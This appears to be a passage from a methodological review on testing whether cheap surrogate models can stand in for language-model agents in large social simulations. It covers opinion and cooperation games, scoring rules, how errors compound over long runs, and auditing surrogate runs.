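*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Light Society. In its largest simulation, a fifth of the agents are influencers. Each round, 1 per cent of the influencers try to sway the ordinary agents connected to them on a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". For each statement, the team collected about 400,000 Gemini 2.0 Flash responses on whether an agent with a given profile would agree, disagree or stay neutral after such a contact.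 They then trained a small neural network to predict the response from the two agents' profiles and opinions.

To check the surrogate network in closed-loop runs, they simulated 10,000 agents five times, with the network making 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the decisions. They judged the opinion curves "qualitatively consistent", with turning points in nearly the same places.

The most important comparison is between the full simulation (0 per cent) and the complete shortcut (100 per cent). The levels in between show whether the error grows steadily or appears suddenly. They also show how the language model responds to situations that the surrogate helped to create, which a one-step test can't show. If the results stayed the same up to 75 per cent and then changed, a researcher could still avoid most of the computation by using the language model for one decision in four.

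Comparing the curves by eye doesn't show how large the differences are, or whether they exceed run-to-run variation or a margin fixed in advance. Two curves can have the same shape and still be five points apart. Measuring the gap would probably have taken only a few repeated runs. In a simulation with a million agents, where the language model made half the decisions, five runs with the same random seed varied by at most 0.34 per cent of their average. If this variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, it would be about 3 per cent with 10,000 agents, or one percentage point for an opinion held by a third of them.

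The design also makes the surrogate's task easier than it would be in a game. Influence runs one way, from influencers whose opinions stay fixed to ordinary agents who influence nobody. A wrong decision by the surrogate can therefore affect only that agent's later decisions, whereas in a public goods game everyone in the group may react to a mistaken defection.

Guan and colleagues' measurements show that the most accurate surrogate isn't always the best one for simulating a group. They saved their surrogate, a neural network, after each of ten passes through the training data and scored each version with F1, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. On a statement about building a city on Mars, the most accurate version had an F1 of 0.843, but its rate of opinion change differed from the language model's by 7.14 percentage points. A later version had an F1 of 0.835 and differed by only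 2.48 points. In related tests, agents changed their opinion on this statement in about 22 per cent of interactions, so an error of 7 points is about a third of that rate.

This can happen when a surrogate always gives the most likely answer and never a rarer one. Selecting surrogates for accuracy can then favour one whose agents change their opinions too rarely, just as CoMem's reward would favour a summary that made an agent always cooperate.

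The type of surrogate also affected the error in the rate of change. On the unemployment statement, five types had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.77, but their errors in the rate of change ranged from 8.6 to 19.4 points. Guan and colleagues recommend shortlisting versions by F1, then choosing the one with the smallest error in the rate of change. That is better than using F1 alone, but both measures use the language model's true starting opinions, so neither replaces a closed-loop test.

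Close agreement between repeated surrogate runs is no evidence of accuracy either. Five simulations of a billion agents, all using only the surrogate, varied by less than 0.01 per cent, but a badly fitted surrogate could be just as consistent.

### Better predictions of individuals, the same forecast for the group

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of El and colleagues' recorded runs to examine whether information that helps predict individuals also helps predict the group. The simplest surrogate used only the round number and the agent's own first and current opinions. Others added the group's average opinion, the neighbours' opinions, or opinions from one or two earlier rounds. Itkin tested the surrogates on 18 questions not used to fit them. Each surrogate generated 200 closed-loop runs from each real starting point, and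 Itkin compared their average opinion in each round with that of the full runs.

The table gives the improvement from each addition, with 95 per cent intervals. Log loss measures how well a surrogate predicts individual decisions, and is higher when the surrogate gave a low probability to what the agent did. The group error is measured on a scale from −1, where everyone disagrees, to +1, where everyone agrees.

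| Added information | Reduction in log loss | Reduction in group error |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' opinions, compared with the group average alone | 0.152 (0.137 to 0.168) | 0.032 (0.019 to 0.047) |
| Opinions from earlier rounds, compared with current ones alone | 0.012 (0.009 to 0.015) | −0.001 (−0.007 to 0.005) |

Neighbours' opinions improved predictions of both individuals and the group. Earlier opinions improved predictions of individuals but gave no clear gain for the group. For new questions on familiar networks, the interval excludes any group gain above about 0.005, which corresponds to a quarter of a percentage point in the share of agents who agree. When the networks were also new, the interval was wider and allowed a gain of nearly one percentage point.

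A surrogate can predict individual agents better and still forecast the group worse. For Llama-3.1-8B on political statements with new networks, adding the neighbours' opinions cut log loss from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the group error from 0.421 to 0.531. The simplest surrogate, whose agents ignored one another, had the worst log loss of the three (0.224) but the smallest group error (0.171). Itkin chose this case after seeing the results, and it covers only six statements, so it shows that such reversals are possible, not that they are common. The group error was also large for Qwen3.5-9B on maths problems, where the surrogate with neighbours' opinions had an error of about 0.49, or roughly 25 percentage points in the share of agents on one side. Itkin's surrogates mostly left out the personas and questions that El and colleagues used, so these errors don't count against the original surrogate.

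Log loss can mislead because it scores each decision separately, whereas the group's result depends on whether the errors cancel out across agents. Suppose one surrogate overstates every agent's chance of cooperating by 3 percentage points, while another overstates it by 10 points for half the agents and understates it by 10 for the rest. The second is worse at predicting individuals, but it correctly predicts the average cooperation rate in the next round.

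Very accurate predictions of individuals do eventually guarantee an accurate group forecast. Let *d* be the surrogate's average excess log loss per decision, compared with a forecaster who knows the language model's true probabilities. With *N* agents, *T* rounds and an outcome whose range is *R*, the error in the expected outcome is at most

*R*√(*NTd*/2),

provided that the agents' decisions within a round are independent given the history. For 32 agents, eight rounds and a range of 2, an excess of 0.01 gives a limit of 2.26, which is larger than the whole range and so guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the excess would have to be under 0.00002. Real errors are usually far below the limit, but only a closed-loop run can show that.

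Itkin also ran new simulations with two other models, Gemma and Qwen, on 20 new statements. Surrogates fitted to older questions predicted individuals better when they used two earlier rounds. For the group, using those rounds raised the error for Gemma and lowered it for Qwen. Itkin then fixed the surrogates and scoring rules in advance, chose 24 more statements and ran 192 new simulations with 16 or 64 agents. In the new data, the intervals for both changes in group error included zero. The effects might still exist, but the first set of statements was a poor basis for deciding whether a surrogate needs memory.

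In the same experiment, some surrogates used the first three real rounds to forecast the next three. Here the earlier opinions did help with Qwen, cutting the squared error of the group forecast by 11.8 per cent. A much simpler surrogate used only two probabilities estimated from those three rounds: the chance that an agent will agree next if it currently agrees, and the chance that it will if it currently disagrees. Its squared error was 0.0135, compared with 0.144 for a network surrogate that Itkin had adjusted to the same rounds. Without this comparison, a researcher might have spent a long time improving the network surrogate.

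### A score that prefers the wrong forecast

Suppose that a group in a cooperation game ends at +1 (full cooperation) with probability 0.9 and at −1 (collapse) otherwise, so the true average is 0.8. Compared with single full runs, this average has a mean absolute error of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36. A surrogate that always ends at +1 has a lower error, 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, although it never produces a collapse.

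Itkin uses this example to show that absolute error can favour a wrong forecast. Squared error ranks these two forecasts correctly, but it can't distinguish the right mix of outcomes from a surrogate that ends at 0.8 every time. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can. It takes the average distance between a surrogate run and a full run, then subtracts half the average distance between two surrogate runs. Lower is better for all three scores:

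| Surrogate's final states | Absolute error of the average | Squared error of the average | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 in 90% of runs, −1 in 10% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Always +1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Always 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The choice of score can affect conclusions. When Itkin rescored an earlier experiment with Qwen Max, adding information about the network clearly improved the group forecast as measured by squared error but not by CRPS.

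The CRPS of the correct surrogate is only slightly better than that of the surrogate that never collapses, so telling them apart reliably by this score would take a couple of hundred full runs. Counting collapses takes fewer. If one group in ten collapses, 29 full runs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one collapse, and a single collapse rules out the surrogate that never collapses.

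### Results that any agents would produce

Before comparing a surrogate with the full simulation, it is worth checking whether the outcome depends on the agents' behaviour at all. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) does this by running the simulation with agents that ignore everything around them. If the outcome still appears, it comes from the rules of the simulation, and reproducing it doesn't show that a surrogate captures the agents' behaviour.

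EconAgent simulates an economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Its published results include Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. When Itkin replaced the households' decisions about work with coin tosses, the correlation was −0.998. Output depends almost entirely on how many households work, so nearly any behaviour would produce the law.

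The public goods game has a similar problem. With seven agents, 20 points each and a multiplier of 1.6, the group's total earnings are always 140 + 0.6*C*, where *C* is the total contribution. A surrogate will therefore reproduce the finding that cooperative groups earn more, even if its contributions are random.

EconAgent's Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to fall as unemployment rises, does depend on behaviour. The published correlation is −0.619. With surrogates fitted to DeepSeek's decisions, it was −0.43 when DeepSeek answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. EconAgent's published runs used a GPT model, so comparing the correlations does not test how well the surrogates reproduce full DeepSeek runs. Itkin acknowledges that a test with the original models is still missing.

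Getting individual behaviour roughly right may not be enough to reproduce what the group does either. Itkin fitted simple traders to decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o, and the fitted traders followed trends and copied their peers as expected. But their simulated market lacked the extreme price swings reported for TwinMarket, the simulation they were meant to reproduce. The swings appeared only when Itkin made trades move prices more strongly. This problem is less likely in a cooperation study because the experimenter knows the payoff rules exactly.

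### The right average from the wrong rules

Choosing by a fair coin toss is a weak baseline when the outcome is the average cooperation rate. A better baseline is to choose at random but cooperate as often as the language model does. This matches the average by construction, so a surrogate has to beat it on something else, such as how much agents differ or how they react to one another.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their networked Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best of nine language models came close to the human cooperation curve. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution of individual cooperation rates was from the human one. On the irregular network, the distance was 0.091 for the language-model agents and 0.074 for simulated players who all cooperated at random at the human average rate, so the random players were closer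 to the people by this measure.

The agents also used different rules from the people. On the regular grid, the agents' probability of cooperating again after cooperating, for a given number of cooperating neighbours, typically differed from the human probability by about 0.4. After defecting, the agents responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction to people.

The baseline in this study is human, so it doesn't test a shortcut. But a surrogate could match full runs just as superficially if errors in its rules cancelled out in the average. That would do no harm if a researcher needed only the average under the conditions already tested. It could matter a great deal if the researcher then added fines or changed the network, because the errors might no longer cancel. A useful extra check is to compare how often agents cooperate after each combination of their own last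 move and their neighbours' moves in the full runs and in the surrogate's closed-loop runs.

### When can one average agent replace many?

Some surrogates save even more computation by treating the whole population as one average agent. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin argues that whether this is safe depends mainly on what each agent perceives. If all agents react to the same number, such as the population's cooperation rate, their individual randomness averages out and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. If separate communities see different numbers, or agents see only their neighbours, some of the error can remain however large the population is.

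For example, suppose that each agent cooperates with a probability equal to the square of the cooperation rate it saw in the last round. In that round, half the communities cooperated at 90 per cent and half at 10 per cent, so the overall rate was 50 per cent. If everyone sees the overall rate, 25 per cent will cooperate next, and a single average agent predicts this correctly. If agents see only their own community's rate, 81 per cent will cooperate in half the communities and 1 per cent in the rest, which is 41 per cent overall, but the average agent still predicts 25 per cent.

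Itkin tested the argument with decision rules fitted to thirteen sets of responses from models by five companies. For twelve of them, the error averaged out when all agents saw the same signal, remained when communities saw different signals, and shrank when the surrogate tracked each community separately. The simulated populations were made up of the fitted rules, not language models, so the test supports the argument about averaging but doesn't show that the rules reproduce a full run.

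Averaging over agents is poorly suited to most cooperation games. In a public goods group of seven, the random variation in the average is still 38 per cent of a single agent's. Agents that remember who cheated them also react to different things, even when they all see the same record. These problems don't rule out giving each agent its own surrogate, as El and colleagues did.

### What exists for cooperation games

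Most work on surrogates is about opinions. Besides the studies above, *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fits simple formulas to the opinions of connected agents. Light Society includes a cooperation experiment, the Trust Game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. But language models make the decisions in that game, so it doesn't test the surrogate.

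Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, come closer to replacing agents in cooperation games. They asked three language models to describe strategies in words and then write them as programs. The programs played 20-round public goods, collective-risk and shared-resource games in groups of up to 256. These programs are not surrogates in the sense used here, because the researchers did not fit them to decisions the models made while playing.

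The team compared the programs with one another, not with the same models choosing move by move. The models could well choose differently, since the team used programs partly because language models sometimes misread a game's history and fail to notice, for instance, that an opponent is copying their moves. A full run would include such mistakes. Willis and colleagues ran each program on all 5,461 possible histories of opponents' cooperation in a four-player, seven-round game. A researcher could give the same histories to the language model and see where its choices differ from the program's.

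Another possible starting point is *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which trains classifiers on artificial games and uses them to match language-model agents to four strategies. Running the matched strategies in place of the agents would take little compute. But the main analysis keeps only matches with a probability above 90 per cent, and surrogates built from those would leave out any behaviour that fits none of the four strategies. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trains a small neural network on a language model's decisions and runs it in closed loop, but the network coordinates movement with a person rather than choosing between selfishness and cooperation.

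Surrogates that reproduce how agents' opinions change may not reproduce how agents cooperate. El and colleagues' agents read only the latest messages, so a surrogate without memory suited them well. But in Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated far less when it could see more past rounds, so a surrogate for it probably needs information from much earlier in the game.

Another difficulty is that a surrogate that predicts only moves doesn't produce messages. In an exploratory test, Itkin gave agents either their neighbours' original messages or just the opinions those messages expressed. The effect on how often agents agreed with the statement differed between Gemma and Qwen. In a game with promises and apologies, replacing messages with bare moves could have a larger effect.

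A first test could therefore use a five-agent public goods game without messages, over 50 rounds. The researcher would fit the surrogate to one set of full runs and test it against the rest. The number of agents replaced would range from zero to five, with 70 runs at each end and 20 at each of the four levels in between. The language model would process about as much text as in 110 full runs, plus whatever the fitting takes. A biased coin and a rule that repeats each agent's last move should go through the same test. If the study compares institutions, the test has to cover each of them, because a surrogate that reproduces cooperation correctly without fines may still react wrongly to a fine.

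## Can agreement over a short run vouch for a long one?

Suppose a shortcut passes an equivalence test against full runs of 50 rounds, and a researcher then uses it to simulate games of 500. The test is practical because the runs are short, but short runs are also where the shortcut saves the least computation. A researcher who could do enough full runs of 500 rounds to test the shortcut at that length would have little need for it.

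Agreement at round 50 is some evidence of agreement at round 500, but a difference could still appear later for three reasons. Small errors may not have had time to build up. The shortcut may make a rare event, such as a collapse, more likely, but the event may not have happened yet. Or the cause of the difference, such as the twentieth rewrite of a summary, may not have occurred yet.

### Small errors that build up

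In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin gives a limit on how far small errors can grow. Take a surrogate that tracks a single number, the group's cooperation rate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ε be the largest error it makes in one round when it starts from the full simulation's true state. Let *L*, the amplification, be the largest factor by which one round of the surrogate can widen a gap between two starting states. Each round multiplies the existing error by at most *L* and adds at most ε:

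*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *Le*ₜ + ε

If the two simulations start from the same state, the error after *T* rounds is at most

ε(*L*ᵀ − 1)/(*L* − 1),

or simply *T*ε when *L* is 1. With a one-step error of 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point, the limits are as follows:

| Amplification *L* | After 50 rounds | After 200 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.099 |
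| 1 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 1.02 | 0.085 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

When *L* is 0.9, old errors fade almost as fast as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds 0.01. When *L* is 1.02, the formula gives about 2.6 after 200 rounds, which is more than the whole range of the cooperation rate. All four surrogates are guaranteed to be within a margin of 0.10 at round 50, but only the first two are at round 500. Itkin's rule of thumb is that when *L* is above 1, one-step accuracy controls the result for only about 1/ln *L* rounds, or about 50 rounds at 1.02. These are worst cases. Errors in opposite directions may cancel, so a surrogate can still be accurate when the formula gives no useful limit on its error.

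In a cooperation game, *L* depends on how agents respond to one another. If everyone contributes exactly what the group averaged in the last round, an error persists unchanged and *L* is 1. If agents drift back towards their own habits, *L* is below 1. If they respond to a shortfall by cutting their contributions by more than the shortfall, *L* is above 1.

Researchers rarely know *L*. For a surrogate with a few variables, they can estimate it by starting two copies from slightly different states and tracking the gap between them. When the shortcut is a window or a summary, the state is many pages of text, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two histories or the largest factor by which it could grow.

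A measured *L* may also hold only for the states in which it was measured. It can vary widely in the shared-resource games in *Theory of Scene*, where whatever remains in the 100-unit pool doubles each round. If the agents take 49 units every round, the pool refills completely and any earlier difference in the harvest disappears, so *L* is 0. If they take 51, the pool refills only to 98. Each missing unit then becomes two in the next round, so *L* is 2. The stock falls to 94, 86, 70 and 38, and the agents empty the pool in the sixth round. A shortcut that raised the total harvest by two units a round could therefore make a pool that would have lasted indefinitely run out in six rounds, unless the agents noticed and took less.

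Retaliation can have the same effect. While everyone cooperates, a slightly different prompt may change nobody's move, so the amplification looks small. After one defection, the same difference may determine whether the victim forgives it or starts a cycle of retaliation. Liu and colleagues describe play with long histories as rigid within a run but very different between runs, because early noise determines which pattern each run settles into. Even with the model they had trained to cooperate, one or two runs in eight fell into mutual undercutting at three of the window lengths they tested in the Traveler's Dilemma, while the other runs mostly cooperated.

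Extrapolating from a short run is risky whenever a simulation has several stable outcomes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) analyses large populations of agents that choose between two words, such as "old" and "young". For most combinations of model and word pair, either one or both of the unanimous choices were stable. A small error near the start will probably not matter if only one is stable, but it can decide which word the population settles on if both are. A shortcut might behave correctly close to each outcome and still send too many populations to one of them, and a short run may end before the populations have diverged.

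However well *L* is measured, the formula also requires the one-step error to stay below ε in every round up to *T*, in the states that the full simulation reaches. A researcher with full runs of 50 rounds can check this only for the first 50. Using the formula for 500 rounds assumes that the error also stays below ε in situations nobody has observed.

### Collapses that have not happened yet

Some errors don't grow but become visible only when an unlikely event occurs. In an invented example, a full run has a 0.0005 chance of collapsing in each round, and a shortcut raises that chance to 0.002. The table shows the share of runs that have collapsed by a given round.

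| Round | Full runs | Shortcut runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 7 points |
| 100 | 4.9% | 18.1% | 13 points |
| 200 | 9.5% | 33.0% | 23 points |
| 500 | 22.1% | 63.2% | 41 points |

At round 50, the difference between the shortcut runs and the full runs is within a margin of 10 points, even with enough runs to measure it perfectly. By round 500, most of the shortcut runs have collapsed and most of the full runs have not, even though the shortcut's error in each round stayed the same.

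A small number of full runs gives little information about such rates. Thirty full runs of 50 rounds contain 1,500 rounds. If the chance of collapse were 0.002 per round, the probability of seeing no collapse would be 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or 4.96 per cent. Thirty runs without a collapse therefore exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates of about 0.002 or higher. At a chance of 0.0015, 53 per cent of runs would collapse by round 500, but all thirty short runs would still avoid collapse about one time in ten. Seeing no collapse in the thirty runs is therefore compatible with that simulation as well as with one that never collapses.

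If the chance of collapse is the same in every round, the strength of the evidence depends on the total number of rounds, however they are divided into runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than a tenth of full runs collapse by round 500, a researcher would need about 285 runs of 50 rounds or 29 runs of 500, all without a collapse. In the five-agent example, the short runs would use about 0.9 billion tokens and the long ones about 9 billion, because agents in short games never read long histories. Researchers can therefore look for rare events with relatively few tokens by using many short runs, provided that collapse is no more likely in round 400 than in round 40.

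The sudden collapses in the 120-round games of *Theory of Scene* are real examples of this. Those games come close to full runs, since every agent is a language model that is shown the stock and everyone's previous harvests. In the pollution scenario, half the runs had ended by round 28, which implies a risk of collapse of about 2.4 per cent a round if the risk was constant. In the pasture scenario, half had ended by round 12, which implies about 5.6 per cent a round on the same assumption.

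There was no downward trend to extrapolate before the round in which the agents divided up the whole pool. Comparing average harvests in the surviving runs would have shown nothing wrong, because the agents' reasoning was the same in every round except for the amount they divided. A shortcut could make the long-run result wrong just by changing how often the agents made that mistake.

### Causes that start late

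A shortcut may also match the full simulation exactly for a while. If agents see only the last 20 rounds, they miss nothing until round 22. The first 21 rounds make up 42 per cent of a 50-round game but only 4 per cent of a 500-round one. If the missing history lowers cooperation by 15 points from round 22 onwards, the average over the whole game falls by about 9 points at 50 rounds and by more than 14 at 500. If the test allows a difference of 10 points, the shortcut passes at 50 rounds only because the average includes the 21 rounds in which agents still saw the full history.

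Measuring cooperation over the last ten rounds avoids this dilution, but the agents still lose more of the record as the run gets longer. At round 50 they have lost the first 29 rounds, and at round 500 the first 479. Summaries also lose more with each rewrite. If a model rewrites the summary every ten rounds, and each rewrite has the 95 per cent chance assumed earlier of retaining a promise from round 3, the chance that the promise is still in the summary is 81 per cent at round 50 and 8 per cent at round 500.

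The full simulation can also change late, sometimes for a reason that the shortcut removes. If a model starts to overlook parts of its prompt once the history reaches a certain length, agents with the full record will begin to behave differently, while agents with a 20-round window will carry on as before. The shortcut runs alone would then not be enough to detect the divergence.

Resource depletion can also change agents' behavior late in a run. While a lake still has plenty of fish, an agent that has forgotten a warning about overfishing may act just like one that remembers it. Remembering the warning affects an agent's choices only when fish become scarce, and a 50-round test may end before then.

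### When cooperation changed in longer runs

Agents' behavior changes late in several published simulations, although few of these runs are long compared with a 500-round study. One common cause is that the agents know when the game will end. In the fishing version of the 120-round games, agents using the method proposed in *Theory of Scene* kept the pool full until the last few rounds and then emptied it. This was sensible because fish left after the final round were worth nothing to them. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* reports that cooperation among three agents similarly collapsed in the final rounds of a ten-round public goods game.

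For this reason, a game that agents expect to last 50 rounds differs from the first 50 rounds of a 500-round game. It includes an endgame that the longer game would reach 450 rounds later. A fair short comparison gives both groups of agents the prompt for the long game and stops them early.

Behaviour can also reverse partway through a run. Guan and colleagues had 300 pairs of agents play a ten-round Ultimatum Game, in which one agent proposes how to divide 100 points and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The average offer fell from 40.0 points in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Refusals rose to 19.0 per cent in round 7, then dropped to about 2 per cent by round 10. Someone who stopped at round 7 would have seen refusals rising, but by round 10 nearly all the agents were accepting much lower offers than at the start.

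In the same team's 10,000-agent opinion simulation, the share of agents who agreed with the statement first fell and then recovered, and the surrogate reproduced this reversal. But if the researchers had compared the surrogate with the full simulation only during the decline, a surrogate that missed the recovery could have looked just as good.

### Longer runs with surrogates

In a small follow-up reported in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity*, Itkin tested what happens when surrogates have to forecast further ahead. Groups of 16 or 64 agents discussed four statements over 12 rounds, using a Gemma model and a Qwen model. Itkin took one set of surrogates from earlier three-round runs and fitted another to new 12-round runs, then tested both on further 12-round runs with new starting opinions and networks.

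For Qwen, fitting to longer runs clearly improved predictions of individual decisions. In surrogates that used the group's average opinion, log loss fell from 0.283 to 0.169. The error in the group forecast, however, rose from 0.169 to 0.217 on the scale from −1 to +1, or from about 8 to 11 percentage points in the share of agents who agreed. The 95 per cent interval for this change runs from a decrease of 0.010 to an increase of 0.085, so it is unclear whether the longer runs made the group forecast better or worse. Scores that avoid the flaw in absolute error gave the same result. For Gemma, neither measure clearly changed.

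These results give extrapolation a little support. The round number was one of the surrogates' inputs, so those fitted to three rounds had to extend any trend they found to round 12, and this did not clearly worsen their group forecasts. But the intervals come from only four statements, and the surrogates fitted to longer runs also had more data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of run length. Itkin points out that 12 rounds don't test long-run stability. The study is also about opinions, and one agent's change of mind need not provoke the kind of retaliation that follows a defection.

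An earlier part of the same study shows that short runs can be too uneventful to test a surrogate. In three-round runs, Itkin had enough data to fit surrogates for 23 combinations of model and question. In nine of them, every agent gave the same answer in every update of the runs used for fitting. In each of those nine, all the surrogates made the same constant prediction, even those that could use the neighbours' opinions. Likewise, fifty rounds of unbroken cooperation can't distinguish a surrogate that forgives from one that retaliates, because neither has had a defection to respond to.

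Guan and colleagues extended their opinion simulation to 5,000 rounds. They tested three statements, each with three ways of assigning the influencers' opinions. In all nine cases, the shares of agents who agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral eventually settled into a narrow band. The team reports no full-fidelity run of that length, so it has not shown that the shares would settle at the same levels if a language model made every decision.

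The shares could be expected to settle, because influence runs only one way in this simulation and an ordinary agent's response depends on the two agents' profiles and current opinions, not on a growing history. Under these rules, almost any surrogate that gives every opinion some chance of changing would produce shares that settle at some level, and the language model should too.

The level is much harder to check with a short run. Suppose that in each round of the full simulation, 0.2 per cent of the agents who agree stop agreeing, and 0.2 per cent of the others start. The share who agree will settle at 50 per cent. If a surrogate makes 0.3 per cent stop agreeing but gets the other rate right, its share will settle at 40 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, the surrogate's error is 0.05 percentage points after one round, about 2 points after 50 rounds and about 9 after 500. Guan and colleagues'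 surrogates misjudged the overall rate of opinion change by several percentage points on some statements, which could shift the final level considerably if the errors were mainly in one direction.

### When a short run can be enough

In that example the error at least stops growing, and researchers have good reason to trust extrapolation when the effects of a simulation's earlier states fade. If *L* is below 1 throughout, the limit on the error is ε/(1 − *L*) however long the run lasts. A researcher who has measured a small one-step error and fast recovery doesn't need a full run of 500 rounds to know that the errors won't accumulate. Repeating the 50-round comparison would be more useful, because it would give a better estimate of ε.

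Some simulations seem to scale regularly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the most cooperative models completed about the same share of the possible tasks whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Weaker cooperators were less predictable. Tripling the ten-round results would have given about 46 completed tasks for o3 and 197 for GPT-5-mini in the 30-round runs, but they completed 80 and 123. o3 needed fewer than half as many messages per task in the longer runs, apparently because the agents had time to overcome their early confusion. A short run would thus have predicted the results of the most cooperative models well, but not those of models whose cooperation was still changing.

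Early behaviour can indicate what will happen over much longer periods. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The towns diverged within the first week. For example, all the agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast died within four days, while all ten running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived to the end. The team repeated each setup several times with broadly the same outcome, and argues that forecasting long-run outcomes from early data is a realistic goal.

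It is easier, though, to see that two towns differ than to forecast where each will end up. Crimes in the mixed town rose quickly at first and then levelled off, whereas in the Gemini 3 Flash town they kept rising almost steadily for all 15 days. The GPT-5-mini town had very few crimes and the Claude town had none, so they looked alike on this measure, but every GPT-5-mini agent died before the end. The towns also differed in the models they ran on. A shortcut that is nearly right would depart from the full simulation by much less, which would be harder to see in a week. The agents in Akkil and colleagues' towns used retrieved memories and diaries, so the experiment doesn't show how agents with a complete record would have developed.

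Evidence that agents' behavior settles can justify extrapolation only if it comes from full runs. Agents that see only the last 20 rounds lose access to everything earlier, so their behavior is likely to settle whether or not it would in the full simulation. Agents with the full history can respond in round 400 to a betrayal in round 4, so their behavior may keep changing long after it has settled in the shortcut.

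A flat cooperation rate is weak evidence of stability, even in a full run. In *Theory of Scene*, harvests were steady right up to the collapse. Agents' thinking can also keep changing while an average stays flat or groups converge. In a seven-day discussion among 150 agents, Guan and colleagues found that opinions became more alike overall, while the reasoning within each of the two initial camps became two to three times as varied.

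Better evidence would be that groups with different pasts come to behave alike. A researcher could start some full runs after ten scripted rounds of cooperation and others after ten of defection. If an equivalence test supported the claim that both sets had the same distribution of outcomes by round 40, this would show that the agents can recover from a bad start. If one set kept cooperating and the other kept defecting, the past would still matter, even if behavior within each set looked steady.

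How fast cooperation recovers matters as much as whether it recovers. Suppose that after a forced defection, the gap between cooperation and its usual level halves every ten rounds. If the shortcut recovers at that speed too, *L* is about 0.93 and a one-step error can grow to at most 15 times its size. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which simulates communities of agents with particular values present or absent, instead uses ordinary fluctuations to estimate recovery speed. It measures the correlation between each departure from the expected population size and the one a step earlier, which was 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another. If departures shrink by a constant proportion, they take about 46 steps to halve in the first case and 16 in the second. A 50-step run would cover three halvings at the faster rate but barely one at the slower, which is too little to show that the community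 had settled.

Finally, the researcher has to check that nothing else is changing in the background. A group may recover from every small disturbance while its lake slowly empties or its summary loses old promises. Recovery in rounds 30 to 50 is then evidence only about the conditions in those rounds. A group also can't recover from a collapse that ends the run. In games where collapse is possible, quick recovery from ordinary defections is therefore no evidence that the shortcut reproduces the right risk of collapse.

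## What can be checked where no full run is affordable?

A team that can't afford full runs of 500 rounds can still afford parts of them. It can have the language model repeat single decisions from a long shortcut run with the whole history restored, or let the agents continue for a few rounds at full fidelity. It might also pay for a few long full runs and use cheap runs to get more information from them. Each check exposes some bad shortcuts and misses others.

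### Auditing decisions inside the shortcut run

Adaptive Prototype Simulation, a method by Zheng and colleagues, checks for errors while the shortcut is running. It simulates public opinion about an invented chemical attack on a subway, with up to 10 million agents. In each round it queries the language model for the choices of a set of typical agents and some unusual ones, then fills in each remaining agent's choice from the typical agents most like it. It also queries the model for a random sample of the filled-in agents, and uses those answers to correct the reported totals but not the run itself.

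The corrected estimate is the share of agents that the shortcut predicts will choose an option, plus the average error that the audit found. With *N* agents,

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *h*ᵢ + (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)/ψᵢ,

where the first sum runs over all agents and the second over the audited ones. Here *h*ᵢ is the predicted probability that agent *i* chooses the option, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the audited agent chose it and 0 if not, and ψᵢ is the agent's chance of being in the audit. Suppose the shortcut predicts that 70 per cent of 1,000 agents will cooperate. The team audits 100 at random and finds 12 fewer cooperators among them than predicted. Each audited agent stands for ten, so the correction is −120/1,000 and the estimate falls to 58 per cent.

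This estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as every filled-in agent has some chance of being audited. Poor predictions only make it noisier.

In a test with 10,000 agents, two versions of the method, one without the correction and one with it, each made about 12,300 queries over eight rounds. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their final results and those of a reference run, in which the language model made every decision, was 0.075 without the correction and 0.019 with it. This measure is 0 for identical distributions, but a small value can correspond to a large error. If half the agents in the reference run chose one of two options, a divergence of 0.075 would mean that about 80 per cent chose it under the shortcut, and 0.019 would mean about 66 per cent (with logarithms to base 2). The conversion is rough because Zheng and colleagues' agents had five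 options, but by the same calculation a cooperation study with a margin of 10 percentage points would need a divergence of at most about 0.007.

They also compared the method with a surrogate modelled on Light Society's. At 10,000 agents, the divergence was 0.014 for the audited method and 0.166 for the surrogate. The comparison favoured the audited method, which made 20,800 queries, while the surrogate was trained on 8,000 answers. The surrogate's only inputs were an agent's profile and the round number, so it couldn't respond to what other agents did. When every method had 15,500 queries, a surrogate that was refitted each round and used each agent's previous choice came within 0.017 of the reference, compared with 0.011 for the audited method. Most of the original gap therefore probably had little to do with auditing.

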